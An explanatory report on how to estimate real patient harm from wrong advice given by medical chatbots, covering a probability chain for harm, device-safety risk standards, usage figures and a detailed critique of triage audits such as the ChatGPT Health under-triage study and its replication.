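# Estimating real patient harm from wrong advice given by medical chatbots

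## What has to be estimated, and why an error rate is not a harm rate

Medical chatbots are programs that answer health questions in ordinary language. Some are general assistants that people also ask about their health, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. Others, such as ChatGPT Health, are built for health questions. Both kinds sometimes give wrong advice, and some of that advice can injure people. Estimating how many people are injured is a problem in risk assessment that draws on emergency medicine, research into telephone advice lines, and the methods engineers use to judge the safety of medical devices.

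Researchers and companies mostly publish how often the advice is wrong, rather than how often it harms patients. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen 71% over two months, but it gave no count of people hurt before or after the fall.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) got closer to real use in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* by collecting complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They picked out 15,555 conversations about health and had another language model grade the answers for the likelihood and severity of harm. The model rated roughly one conversation in five as high-risk. But the researchers did not trace what happened to the users, and they describe the grades as "measures of risk rather than of realized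 harm". Some users in the high-risk conversations will have been healthy, and others will have ignored the answer, or followed it and recovered anyway.

### The vocabulary

Much of the advice that can injure someone is triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it. Under-triage is advice less urgent than the condition requires, such as telling someone having a heart attack to book an appointment for next week, and over-triage is advice more urgent than it requires, such as sending someone with a cold to the emergency department. Under-triage can delay emergency care, and over-triage can fill clinics with people who do not need to be there, as Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* points out.

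A harm of omission comes from leaving out something the patient needed, and a harm of commission from recommending something the patient should not have had. Under-triage usually causes harm by omission, but the triage terms don't cover every harm, because a chatbot can pick the right level of care and still suggest a dangerous dose. Among the failures that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella catalogued, missing warnings and failure to refer the user to a professional are omissions, while unsafe medication advice is commission. They also cite a simulated-patient study by Si and colleagues in which ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines in 23 of 27 trials. The diagnosis was correct in 16 of those 23, so a test that scored only diagnosis would have passed all 16.

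Most testing relies on vignettes, short written patient cases with an answer that clinicians have agreed on in advance. Researchers have tested both chatbots and symptom checkers this way. Symptom checkers are websites or apps, usually older than language models, that ask about symptoms and suggest causes or a level of care. The people who write the vignettes decide how many are emergencies, so a vignette score does not measure the case mix, meaning the proportions of emergencies, urgent problems and minor problems among the people who really ask. It also does not measure the follow rate, the share of people who follow the advice.

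A severity weight is the number by which an analyst multiplies an error to reflect how badly it could injure someone. Outcome linkage means joining records of the advice to later hospital, emergency or death records for the same person. It lets the analyst look for the injuries themselves instead of having to build up an estimate of harm from its parts.

### The chain

In words, the parts are: conversations × share with a condition that matters × probability of wrong advice × probability that the person follows it × probability that following it injures them × severity. As a formula:

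Expected harm = N × P(C) × P(W | C) × P(F | C, W) × P(I | C, W, F) × S

The vertical bar reads "given". P(W | C) is the probability of wrong advice given that the person has a condition that matters.

- N is the number of health conversations in the period and population of interest. One illness can run through several conversations, so an analyst who treats each as a fresh chance of injury will count some patients twice.
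- P(C) is the share of conversations in which the patient has a condition that makes wrong advice dangerous. For under-triage that means a serious illness. For drug advice it may be a pregnancy, a failing kidney or another medicine that turns an ordinary tablet into a hazard.
- P(W | C) is the probability that the advice is wrong for such a patient. Vignette tests measure this factor and no other: the 52% of emergencies that ChatGPT Health under-triaged in one test, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026), is an estimate of it.
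- P(F | C, W) is the follow rate for wrong advice among people who have the condition. It need not equal the follow rate for advice in general, since someone in severe pain may go to hospital whatever the screen says.
- P(I | C, W, F) is the probability that acting on the advice injures the person. A day's delay can be fatal in sepsis and makes little difference to a broken toe.
- S is the severity of the injury, from a week of avoidable pain to death. Where several levels of severity are possible, Casus Consulting, a regulatory consultancy, advises estimating a separate probability for each. An average struck too early would hide a few deaths among many trivial injuries.

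Each probability has to be conditional on the events before it, and ignoring this can make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose 1,000 conversations include 20 emergencies, and 50 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. An analyst who multiplies the two overall rates, 2% and 5%, expects one emergency with wrong advice. But if the chatbot gives wrong advice in half of the emergencies and makes its other 40 errors on minor complaints, there are ten such emergencies, even though the overall error rate is still 5%.

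Error and patient behavior are not independent either. Ashwin Ramaswamy, who led the ChatGPT Health test, told Digital Health that the product did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke and struggled where the danger is not immediately obvious. Patients in these less obvious emergencies presumably have the least reason to overrule a reassuring answer. If so, patients follow wrong advice more often than the average follow rate across all emergencies would suggest.

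Even the judgment that an answer is wrong depends on who receives it. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave their grading model the facts each user had revealed in earlier conversations, it rated about one in four conversations that had looked safe in isolation as unsafe for that user.

The formula describes one route to injury, and a full estimate adds up several. Under-triage, over-triage and bad treatment advice each need a separate chain with its own numbers. The term "condition that matters" fits over-triage awkwardly, because most people at risk have nothing serious wrong, and the injury comes from needless tests or treatment.

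### Its source in device safety

Engineers who assess medical devices have long worked this way. Their international standard, ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Harm to people means injury or damage to their health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard.

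An annex to the standard splits the probability of harm, P, in two. As worded in Outsourced Pharma (2021), a trade publication, P1 is "the probability of a hazardous situation occurring", P2 is "the probability of a hazardous situation leading to harm", and P is their product. The article warns against the common mistake of believing that a hazardous situation always ends in harm.

Advice fits this scheme with one adjustment. Incorrect information harms no one directly, as the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device software, explains; it is one element in a chain of causes. For a chatbot, then, the hazard is the untreated disease or the wrong drug, and the hazardous situation begins when a sick person acts on the advice, for instance by staying in bed with a spreading infection. That gives

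P1 = P(C) × P(W | C) × P(F | C, W)

P2 = P(I | C, W, F)

An error rate is thus one of three terms inside P1, and P2 is missing from it altogether.

Practitioners disagree about how useful it is to split the probability of harm into P1 and P2. In Bills and O'Leary's *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), an online exchange between two of them, Dan O'Leary argued that nobody should use P1 and P2. O'Leary called the concept "pedagogical and not practical" and noted that the annex is informative, so it creates no requirements. O'Leary is right about the annex, but multiplying P1 by P2 is an application of the chain rule of probability, which holds whether or not a standard includes it. The practical complaint is harder to dismiss, because someone has to supply the numbers. The companion guidance from ISO (2020) has a clause for risks whose probability cannot be estimated, and several links in the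 chatbot chain come close to that description.

The method also does not depend on whether a chatbot is legally a medical device. That status depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do, and Microsoft, for example, states that Copilot is not intended to diagnose or treat disease. ISO allows the same process to be used for products that are not medical devices in some jurisdictions. It also asks manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes unintended uses that result from readily predictable human behavior. Asking a general assistant whether chest pain can wait until Monday seems to be an example.

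### Gross harm, net harm and three different questions

Everything so far concerns gross harm, which is the injuries caused by wrong advice, without subtracting those the advice prevented. Net harm is the number of injuries among people who used the chatbot minus the number the same people would have had without it. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a woman in Indonesia whose family attributed her sudden loss of vision to fatigue. Her daughter asked ChatGPT, which warned of a possible hypertensive crisis and stroke, and the woman went to hospital. Any injury she avoided as a result would lower the estimate of net harm but not of gross harm. The anecdote comes from the company that sells the product and doesn't show how common such cases are, but it shows why net harm can be negative even when gross harm is large.

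Which of the two an analyst needs depends on the question, and people who argue about chatbot safety are often asking different ones.

The useful quantity for deciding whether a product is safe to release is harm per thousand conversations among its likely users, compared with a limit set beforehand. ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level, so the manufacturer or regulator has to defend the limit. Because a mistaken approval can injure people, the pessimistic end of the estimate deserves more attention than the middle. The decision should also consider net harm, since withholding a product has consequences for the people who would have used it.

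Comparing the safety of two models takes much less data than estimating the harm either one causes. If the same people would bring the same problems to either model and treat its answers the same way, most of the factors linking errors to harm cancel, and only the ratio of severity-weighted error rates remains. A good set of vignettes may be enough to estimate that ratio. The factors don't cancel if one model is more persuasive than the other. If a model makes half as many errors but users follow its advice twice as often, it causes as much harm as the other model.

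Estimating how many people are harmed in a country each year requires an absolute value for every factor, because none of them cancel out. The values have to be for that country, including a count of conversations that excludes the rest of the world, and the answer has to be labeled as gross or net. OpenAI responded to the 52% result by saying that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product. That is a serious objection to a national count based on vignettes, but a weaker one to a comparison of two models on the same cases.

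### How many people ask

OpenAI publishes the largest totals. In January 2026 it reported that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day. (Digital Health mistakenly reported this as 40 million US adults.) One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, asked about healthcare each week. On July 23 OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) raised the weekly figure to more than 300 million. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* gives the January figure as 230 million, a little above the 200 million implied by OpenAI's January report, so the rate of growth is approximate.

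None of these figures is N, the number of conversations at the start of the chain, because they count people. Forty million people a day makes 280 million person-days a week. If each included at least one conversation, ChatGPT alone was handling at least about 280 million health conversations a week at the start of the year.

Microsoft's total is harder to use because it covers more than its chatbot. *Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, reports over 50 million health questions a day across Microsoft's consumer products, including the Bing search engine as well as Copilot. Fortune (2026) reported on March 12 that Copilot handled all of these questions, which overstates what is known about the chatbot.

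Most of this traffic has little to do with triage. Tolmachev and colleagues studied over half a million Copilot health conversations from January 2026 and found that nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms, test results or conditions. They add that questions phrased in general terms may also stem from a personal worry. In the four countries that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied, questions about symptoms and about managing a condition made up roughly a third. The user is not always the patient. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* reports OpenAI's estimate that people in the US sent more than 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare in October 2026.

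Surveys are better than company totals for estimating use in a single country. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organization, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. In a larger KFF poll of 2,480 adults in May, 29% reported doing so at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. OpenAI's own survey, published in its January report, found that three in five US adults had used AI for health within a three-month period. That is almost double KFF's figure for a whole year, but KFF's figure is safer to use because its sample was nationally representative.

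The most useful figure for the chain is the smaller share of adults, 16% in the KFF poll from early in the year, who said they had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek medical care. West Health (2026), which surveyed over 5,500 adults with Gallup in late 2025, equates a quarter of US adults with 66 million people. On that base, 16% is about 42 million people a year asking a chatbot something close to a triage question.

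In the same survey, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report that 14% of recent users skipped a visit to a provider because of what AI told them, and they project this to 14 million adults. The denominator seems to have changed, because 14% of 66 million is about 9 million, and recent users can only be part of those 66 million. The percentage is therefore the better figure to use, but it measures changed decisions rather than injuries, and some of the skipped visits will have been unnecessary.

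## Measuring how often the advice is wrong

Researchers have measured P(W | C), the probability of wrong advice, far more often than any other factor in the chain. They usually run audits, in which testers put a fixed set of cases to a product and mark the replies against an answer key. Audits are cheap and repeatable, and they don't put patients at risk. But testers have to choose the cases, decide the right answers, enter the symptoms and mark the replies, and a different choice at any step can change the measured error rate a great deal.

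### How an audit is built

Most audits use cases that clinicians wrote or took from textbooks. In *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) object that such cases are too tidy, because the writer already knows the diagnosis and often includes findings that a person at home wouldn't have. They prefer to sample real patients' cases, in the proportions in which people bring them to symptom checkers. Their *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* (2024) used 45 cases in patients' own words, of which only two were emergencies. Two cases are too few to show how a product handles emergencies, even if that share is realistic. An auditor who wants P(W | C) for heart attacks or sepsis needs far more emergencies than their natural share, and can adjust the results to match the real case mix afterwards.

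Clinicians provide the answer key. Kopka and Feufel recommend that two panels of physicians rate the cases separately, then discuss their disagreements until they reach consensus. Many studies have used less rigorous methods, sometimes relying on the judgment of a single triage nurse. A key can also accept two neighboring levels of urgency when both are defensible, but the more often it does so, the fewer errors the audit can find.

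A short vignette doesn't contain the answers to all of a symptom checker's questions. When an answer is missing, clinicians tend to infer what the patient would have said, while laypeople guess or ignore the question, so the score depends partly on who enters the case. Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* by telling testers to enter only the information in the vignette.

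Kopka and Feufel also propose having at least two people enter each case and counting the advice most of them receive. This is reasonable for ranking products, but it discards information that a harm estimate needs. If two testers enter an emergency case and are told to seek emergency care, but another is told to use self-care, the majority vote records a correct answer even though one in three testers received dangerous advice. The same problem arises with a single tester, because a chatbot can give different replies to the same message.

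Finally, someone has to assign each reply a level of urgency. Kopka and Feufel classify advice as emergency, non-emergency or self-care. They count advice to see a doctor within a day as non-emergency, but suggest repeating the analysis with it counted as an emergency. A chatbot's reply is harder to classify, because it may be several paragraphs long and recommend different things depending on how the patient feels in an hour.

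### Ten years of symptom-checker audits

Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, set the pattern for most later audits. They tested 23 free symptom checkers on 45 vignettes. Fifteen were emergencies such as a blood clot in the lung, 15 needed ordinary medical care, and 15 were complaints such as colds that people could treat themselves. The triage advice was right 57% of the time overall, 80% for emergencies, 55% for cases needing ordinary care and 33% for self-care cases. Individual products scored from 33% to 78%. Most errors advised more urgent care than the case needed.

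In 2020, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues tested 22 symptom checkers on the same 45 vignettes used in 2015 (*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, 2022). Median accuracy fell only slightly, from 59.1% to 55.8%, but the mix of errors changed. In 2015 the products over-triaged almost three times as often as they under-triaged. By 2020 the two errors were about equally common, and the products missed more than 40% of emergencies, roughly double the earlier share. Only eight products were in both samples, so some of the change may come from new products rather than from old ones getting worse.

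Systematic reviews of these audits found that scores varied widely. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reported average triage accuracy between 49% and 90%, depending on the study. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and judged that 17 had at least one area of high or unclear risk of bias, most often because the cases were fictitious and clear-cut. One product, Symptomate, scored 11.5% in one study and 77.8% in another.

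The two reviews report different triage accuracy for the same study, in which Gilbert and colleagues tested symptom checkers on 200 vignettes. Wallace and colleagues give the average as 90.1%, and Kopka and colleagues give it as 25.9%. Gilbert's team measured safety as well as accuracy, so the higher figure probably counts any advice that was urgent enough, while the lower one counts only exact matches. Both measures are sensible, but they imply error rates of 10% and 74%, so an analyst who used the wrong one would be off by a factor of about seven.

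Kopka and colleagues also covered the first studies of language models. On average, the models got 67% of emergencies right, compared with 68% for laypeople and 75% for symptom checkers. They recognized only 11% of self-care cases. The models were GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so the figures are of little use for judging current products.

Kopka and Feufel examined whether each vignette works as a test item, using two statistics that psychologists use to check exam questions. Item difficulty is the share of test-takers who get the case right. Item-total correlation measures whether those who get it right also do well on other cases of the same urgency. A negative correlation means that better performers are more likely to get the case wrong, which suggests a fault in the case or its answer. Six of the 45 cases had a negative correlation for laypeople, and six did for symptom checkers. The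 method did not work for the five language models. They all got the same nine cases wrong, and only six cases had a positive correlation.

This procedure selects cases that separate good products from bad ones, which may not be the cases that matter for estimating harm. An emergency that every chatbot misses doesn't help rank them, but it could be the most important case in the set. Kopka and Feufel partly address this in their 2026 framework, where they would keep an unsolved case if it is clinically plausible and physicians can solve it.

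### The ChatGPT Health test

The 52% figure that Digital Health reported comes from Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues' *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), which *Nature Medicine* published in February. The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios across 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which combined four variables: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) gives lack of insurance or transportation as examples of obstacles. The team collected the 960 replies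 on January 9–11, days after ChatGPT Health launched.

Each message included instructions for ChatGPT Health to answer with one letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now. ChatGPT Health was to use only the information in the message and pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

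Three physicians on the team set the answer key from published guidelines. They accepted a single letter for half of the vignettes and two neighboring letters for the other half. Their agreement was very high (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), probably in part because one of them had compiled the guidelines they all used.

On the vignettes with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at the ends. It answered 93% of the B cases and 77% of the C cases correctly, but it over-triaged 65% of the A cases, in which the patient could have stayed at home, and under-triaged 52% of the D cases, which were emergencies. Word and Brown's *ChatGPT Health 'Under-Triaged' Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* describes one of the over-triaged cases, in which ChatGPT Health advised a patient with a three-day sore throat to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

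Some readers have mistaken the 35% and 48% for error rates. The mistake is easy to make because the abstract, reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, puts both numbers in brackets after a phrase about "the most dangerous failures". Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) calls the system "most error-prone" in non-urgent (35%) and emergency (48%) scenarios. This misreading makes over-triage look about half as common as it was.

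The 52% is based on only 64 of the 960 replies. Only four vignettes had D as their single right answer, two versions of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when a person with diabetes lacks insulin). Ramaswamy and colleagues counted under-triage in 28 of the 32 asthma replies and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis replies, or 33 of 64 in total. All 33 gave C instead of D, which is one level too low.

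One of the journal's reviewers noted in the peer review file that race, gender and the other variations hardly changed the replies, so testing the 16 conditions was close to asking the same question 16 times. The 52% figure is a fairly solid measure of how ChatGPT Health handled these two cases, but the sample size is only two if the figure is used as an estimate for emergencies in general.

After the reviewer pointed out the small number of emergencies, the team tested four more textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 replies. Adding these to the original 64 gives 33 misses in 192, or 17%. Both this figure and the original 52% depend on which conditions the team included, so neither is the miss rate for emergencies in general. The miss rates for individual conditions are more useful: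 88% for asthma, 16% for ketoacidosis and zero for the other four.

Dangerous advice can also count as correct under the answer key. For 12 scenarios, including appendicitis, bleeding in the upper gut and high potassium in a kidney patient, the physicians accepted either C or D, and 99.5% of the replies fell in that range. But a patient with appendicitis who waits 48 hours may still come to harm, and this audit could not detect that harm.

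When a friend or relative played down the symptoms, the effect on the chatbot's advice was real but narrower than the headline odds ratio of 11.7 suggests. In vignettes with two acceptable answers, the advice shifted from its baseline in 13.3% of cases with such reassurance and 3.3% without it. Most of the 40 shifts stayed within the accepted range, and only 21 were toward less urgent care. In urgent and emergency cases with a single right answer, under-triage was slightly less common when someone had played down the symptoms (13% against 18%), a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment shows that a friend or relative's opinion can sway advice in borderline cases, but it gives little basis for adding injuries to an estimate of harm.

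The team also found a failure that triage scores would not measure. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user may be suicidal. The banner never appeared in ten of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and appeared at least some of the time in the other four. For one patient, who had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 replies when the message gave only symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal laboratory results.

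### How much of the error comes from the test

According to Word and Brown, OpenAI objected that people are meant to ask ChatGPT Health follow-up questions rather than rely on a single response. A peer reviewer had made a similar point about requiring the chatbot to choose a letter as its answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that fixed letters make the marking reproducible, but acknowledged that they had tried no other wording. They also argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, because real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than a physician's vignette does. Their own emergency data provide little support for this argument. Under-triage was 47% when the vignette gave only symptoms and 56% when it included test results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

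Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested the objection directly in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Across two studies, they ran eleven model configurations in six formats.

The first study used 17 new scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction. Five models did better with patient-style messages and free replies (70.1% correct) than under the original instructions (63.6%). In the asthma case, with the content held fixed, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in prose. GPT-5.2 went from 4 runs to 25, and both of Anthropic's Claude models recommended it in all 25 runs either way.

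The second study is the better test, because the researchers used the original 60 vignettes and varied the wording and the form of the answer separately. They ran only the baseline version of each vignette, without the 16 variations. Six models gave these results:

| Wording of the case | Form of the reply | Accepted answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
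| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy barely changes from row to row, while the under-triage rate triples. Free text now looks worse, the opposite of what the first study found. Fraile Navarro and colleagues claimed in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation rescues triage, but they withdrew the claim and narrowed the title.

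Much of the 50% comes from how the replies were marked. Every free-text reply counted as under-triage had received a C, and none had received a lower grade. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones now, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The two language models that graded the replies were told to mark only the main recommendation, so they recorded same-day care as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of free-text replies made the urgency depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, but a single-message test ends before the patient can answer. The safety of such advice depends on whether the patient does the checking, which no marking scheme can establish.

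Under the original instructions, all the misses came from the vignette that describes an asthma attack by symptoms alone. The fuller version describes a 36-year-old who has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, with lowered oxygen, a peak flow well below normal and slightly raised carbon dioxide. Ramaswamy and colleagues read those measurements as a sign of impending respiratory failure. The symptoms-only version omits them but keeps D as the correct answer. The physician who audited the replication judged C appropriate and safe for the sampled reply to that version. Only one physician did the audit, and that physician co-authored the replication paper, but the physicians who set the original answer key were also authors of the original paper.

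This dispute over the answer key greatly affects the under-triage rate. If C is accepted for the symptoms-only asthma case, the same replies from ChatGPT Health contain 18 misses instead of 33, and its under-triage rate falls from 52% to 28%. If C is accepted for both versions, five misses remain and the rate is 8%.

Even so, ChatGPT Health did worse than the replication's six models on the asthma vignette that included the measurements. Under the original instructions, all six chose the emergency department in every run, while ChatGPT Health chose it in 3 of 16. Because the instructions were the same, the format cannot by itself explain the gap. According to the original team's log, the product ran on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, which may be part of the reason.

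Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that one product repeatedly advised a patient with worrying test results to wait, during one week of January 2026. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the error rate on such cases depends heavily on the form of the answer, although they can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges mark it. An analyst can use the original study as evidence of a specific weakness in asthma cases, but it would be a mistake to use the 52% figure in the chain as P(W | C) for all emergencies.

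### Physicians' ratings of everyday questions

Triage vignettes leave out most of what people ask. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, collected 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. All were requests for advice on diagnosis or treatment in internal medicine, women's health or pediatrics. The researchers put each question to four chatbots with no added instructions. Physicians then rated the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

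The physicians found a problem in 21.6% of the answers from Anthropic's Claude, 27.5% from Google's Gemini, 31.5% from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 43.2% from Meta's Llama. They labeled 5% of Claude's answers and about 13% of GPT-4o's and Llama's "unsafe", meaning that they could harm a patient who acted on them. Several chatbots recommended giving water to infants, which can be fatal. Others did not question the user's own diagnosis. For example, when asked about sciatica in pregnancy, GPT-4o did not mention that the back pain could be early labor.

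A single physician, working without an answer key, rated all four chatbots' answers to each question. A strict or lenient rater therefore affects all four equally, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the rates. The researchers also picked the kind of question most likely to produce dangerous advice. Their estimate of over 2 million a month is for unsafe responses, not injuries. They multiplied 5% by 43 million, which they give both as the number of people who ask chatbots medical questions and as the number of questions.

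The paper appeared in 2025, but it is a poor guide to the products people use now because the team gathered nearly all the answers between September and December 2024, from models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In a newer but much smaller study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the auditing physician rated 20 of 23 replies from early-2026 models as clinically safe. The team deliberately weighted that sample toward hard cases, and they warn against reading the result as evidence that any model is safe. The two studies' results are not directly comparable because the cases and standards differ.

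### What an audit should record

A pass rate can't be converted into an estimate of harm, because it leaves out the type of each error, which the later steps of the estimate need. Schmieding and colleagues' reanalysis of Semigran's data found that 11 symptom checkers missed 27 emergencies, advising non-emergency care in 22 of them and self-care in the other five. A patient who sees a doctor the next day has another chance to have the emergency recognized, which a patient who stays at home may not get.

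Estimating harm requires knowing the patient's condition as well as the direction of the error. Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded 43 under-triaged replies among the cases with a single right answer. These included 33 replies to emergencies and seven about a low platelet count on a routine blood test, where ChatGPT Health advised monitoring at home instead of a visit within weeks. A simple count of under-triaged replies gives those seven the same weight as the asthma attacks.

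For each reply, then, an auditor who wants to estimate harm later should keep:

- The patient's condition, age and relevant history, with the clinicians' separate answers as well as the agreed one. An analyst can then recalculate the error rate under a different key, as with the asthma case.
- The advice in terms of time and place, such as "emergency department now" or "family doctor within two days". This preserves the direction and size of the error, and stops same-day care from turning into a 48-hour wait.
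- Any conditions attached to the advice, and any question the chatbot asked before giving it.
- Errors that have nothing to do with urgency, such as a missing warning or an unsafe dose, marked as omission or commission.
- The exact message, the model version, the date and every repeated run, including the runs that disagree with the majority.

Little of this takes much extra work, since most of it is already in the raw data before someone reduces it to a score. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could rework the original study only because Ramaswamy's team had released its prompts and replies. They would add a test in which the patient's answers are scripted in advance, so that a chatbot can ask questions before anyone marks its advice.

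Auditors can also start from cases where triage has already gone wrong. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* built its vignettes from official reports of such events and changed the clinical summaries as little as possible. Physicians rather than patients entered the symptoms, which may have made the product seem to perform better than it would with patients. Vignettes like these test a product on situations known to be dangerous, but auditors can't use them to estimate how often ordinary users get bad advice.

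## Adjusting for who asks and how they ask

The overall error rate in an audit depends on how many emergencies the auditors include. Suppose a test has 400 cases, 100 of them emergencies, and a chatbot under-triages 52 of the 100, the rate Ramaswamy and colleagues reported for ChatGPT Health. Missed emergencies then make up 13% of the test. But if only 1% of real symptom questions come from someone with an emergency, the same chatbot misses an emergency in 0.52% of all symptom questions. An analyst who applied the 13% to a million symptom questions would predict 130,000 missed emergencies instead of 5,200.

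### Reweighting by case mix

The remedy is to keep a separate error rate for each kind of case, and then combine the rates in the proportions found in real use:

Error rate among users = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₖeₖ

Here p is the share of real conversations that belong to each kind of case, and e is the error rate the audit found for that kind. Epidemiologists call this method direct standardization and use it to compare death rates between countries with different age structures.

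Reweighting can raise the estimated rate of unnecessary referrals while lowering that of missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health's error rates were 65% for home-care cases, 7% for appointments within weeks, 23% for appointments within two days and 52% for emergencies. If the four kinds of case were equally common, the overall error rate would be 37%. If the real proportions were 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, the overall rate would rise to 44%, nearly all of it from sending people to a doctor when they could have stayed at home, while missed emergencies would fall to 0.52% of conversations. An analyst should reweight the two errors separately because they harm people in different ways.

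The proportions also have to match the conversations being counted. In the example, emergencies make up 1% of symptom questions, but only about a fifth of health conversations concern the user's own symptoms or conditions. If the other four-fifths contain no emergencies, emergencies make up 0.2% of all health conversations and missed emergencies about 0.1%. Applying the 0.52% miss rate for symptom questions to a company's total health conversations would overstate the number of missed emergencies fivefold.

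Emergencies need their own reweighting by condition, because ChatGPT Health missed 88% of the asthma cases, 16% of the ketoacidosis cases and none of the four textbook emergencies added later. If asthma attacks were 5% of real emergencies and ketoacidosis 2%, and the chatbot handled every other emergency as well as it handled the textbook ones, it would miss about 5% of emergencies overall. The last assumption is generous, since the team tested only six conditions, but the example shows that the mix of conditions can matter as much as the share of emergencies.

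### What people ask, and when

The most detailed public breakdown of what people ask is Microsoft's *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), a version of which appeared in *Nature Health*. It gives the full results behind the Copilot figures quoted earlier. The conversations all came from consumer accounts in January 2026, and about 22% were from the United States. A language model summarized each conversation, and a classifier sorted the conversations into twelve kinds of request.

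General information was the largest category, at over 40%. Among the symptom questions, 33% were about new or unexpected symptoms, 15% about recurring ones and 13% about laboratory or imaging results. Personal conversations make up a fifth of health conversations, and symptom questions are only part of that fifth, so new symptoms account for at most about 6.5% of health conversations by the classifier's labels. The true share may be higher, because the classifier labels ambiguous questions, such as one about the side effects of metformin, as general information.

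Personal questions about symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night. Most vignettes don't mention the time, although it affects which triage options are safe. For example, a person told at 11 p.m. to see a doctor today has to choose between going to the emergency department and waiting until morning.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues did not sort the conversations by urgency, so crushing chest pain and a mild rash both count as symptom questions. Their data help narrow N to the relevant conversations, but they don't provide P(C), the share of those conversations that involve a dangerous condition. The data also cover only one product in one month, when New Year's resolutions may have increased the number of questions about diet and exercise.

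### How real emergencies differ from written ones

Even with the right proportions, reweighting assumes that a chatbot misses real emergencies as often as it misses the same kind of emergency in a written vignette. Some real emergencies are easier to recognize. A frightened person may write only that their father's face has dropped on one side, while a vignette writer might add distracting details. But many people with an obvious emergency call an ambulance without consulting a chatbot, so a larger share of the emergencies chatbots see would be unclear ones.

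Real messages are also short. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,000 real health conversations from two public archives of chatbot use. The average user message was 24 tokens, or roughly 18 words, and 55% of the conversations ended after one exchange. Vignettes written by physicians usually give the patient's age, relevant history, and how long and severe the symptoms are, but a patient may not know that any of these details matter.

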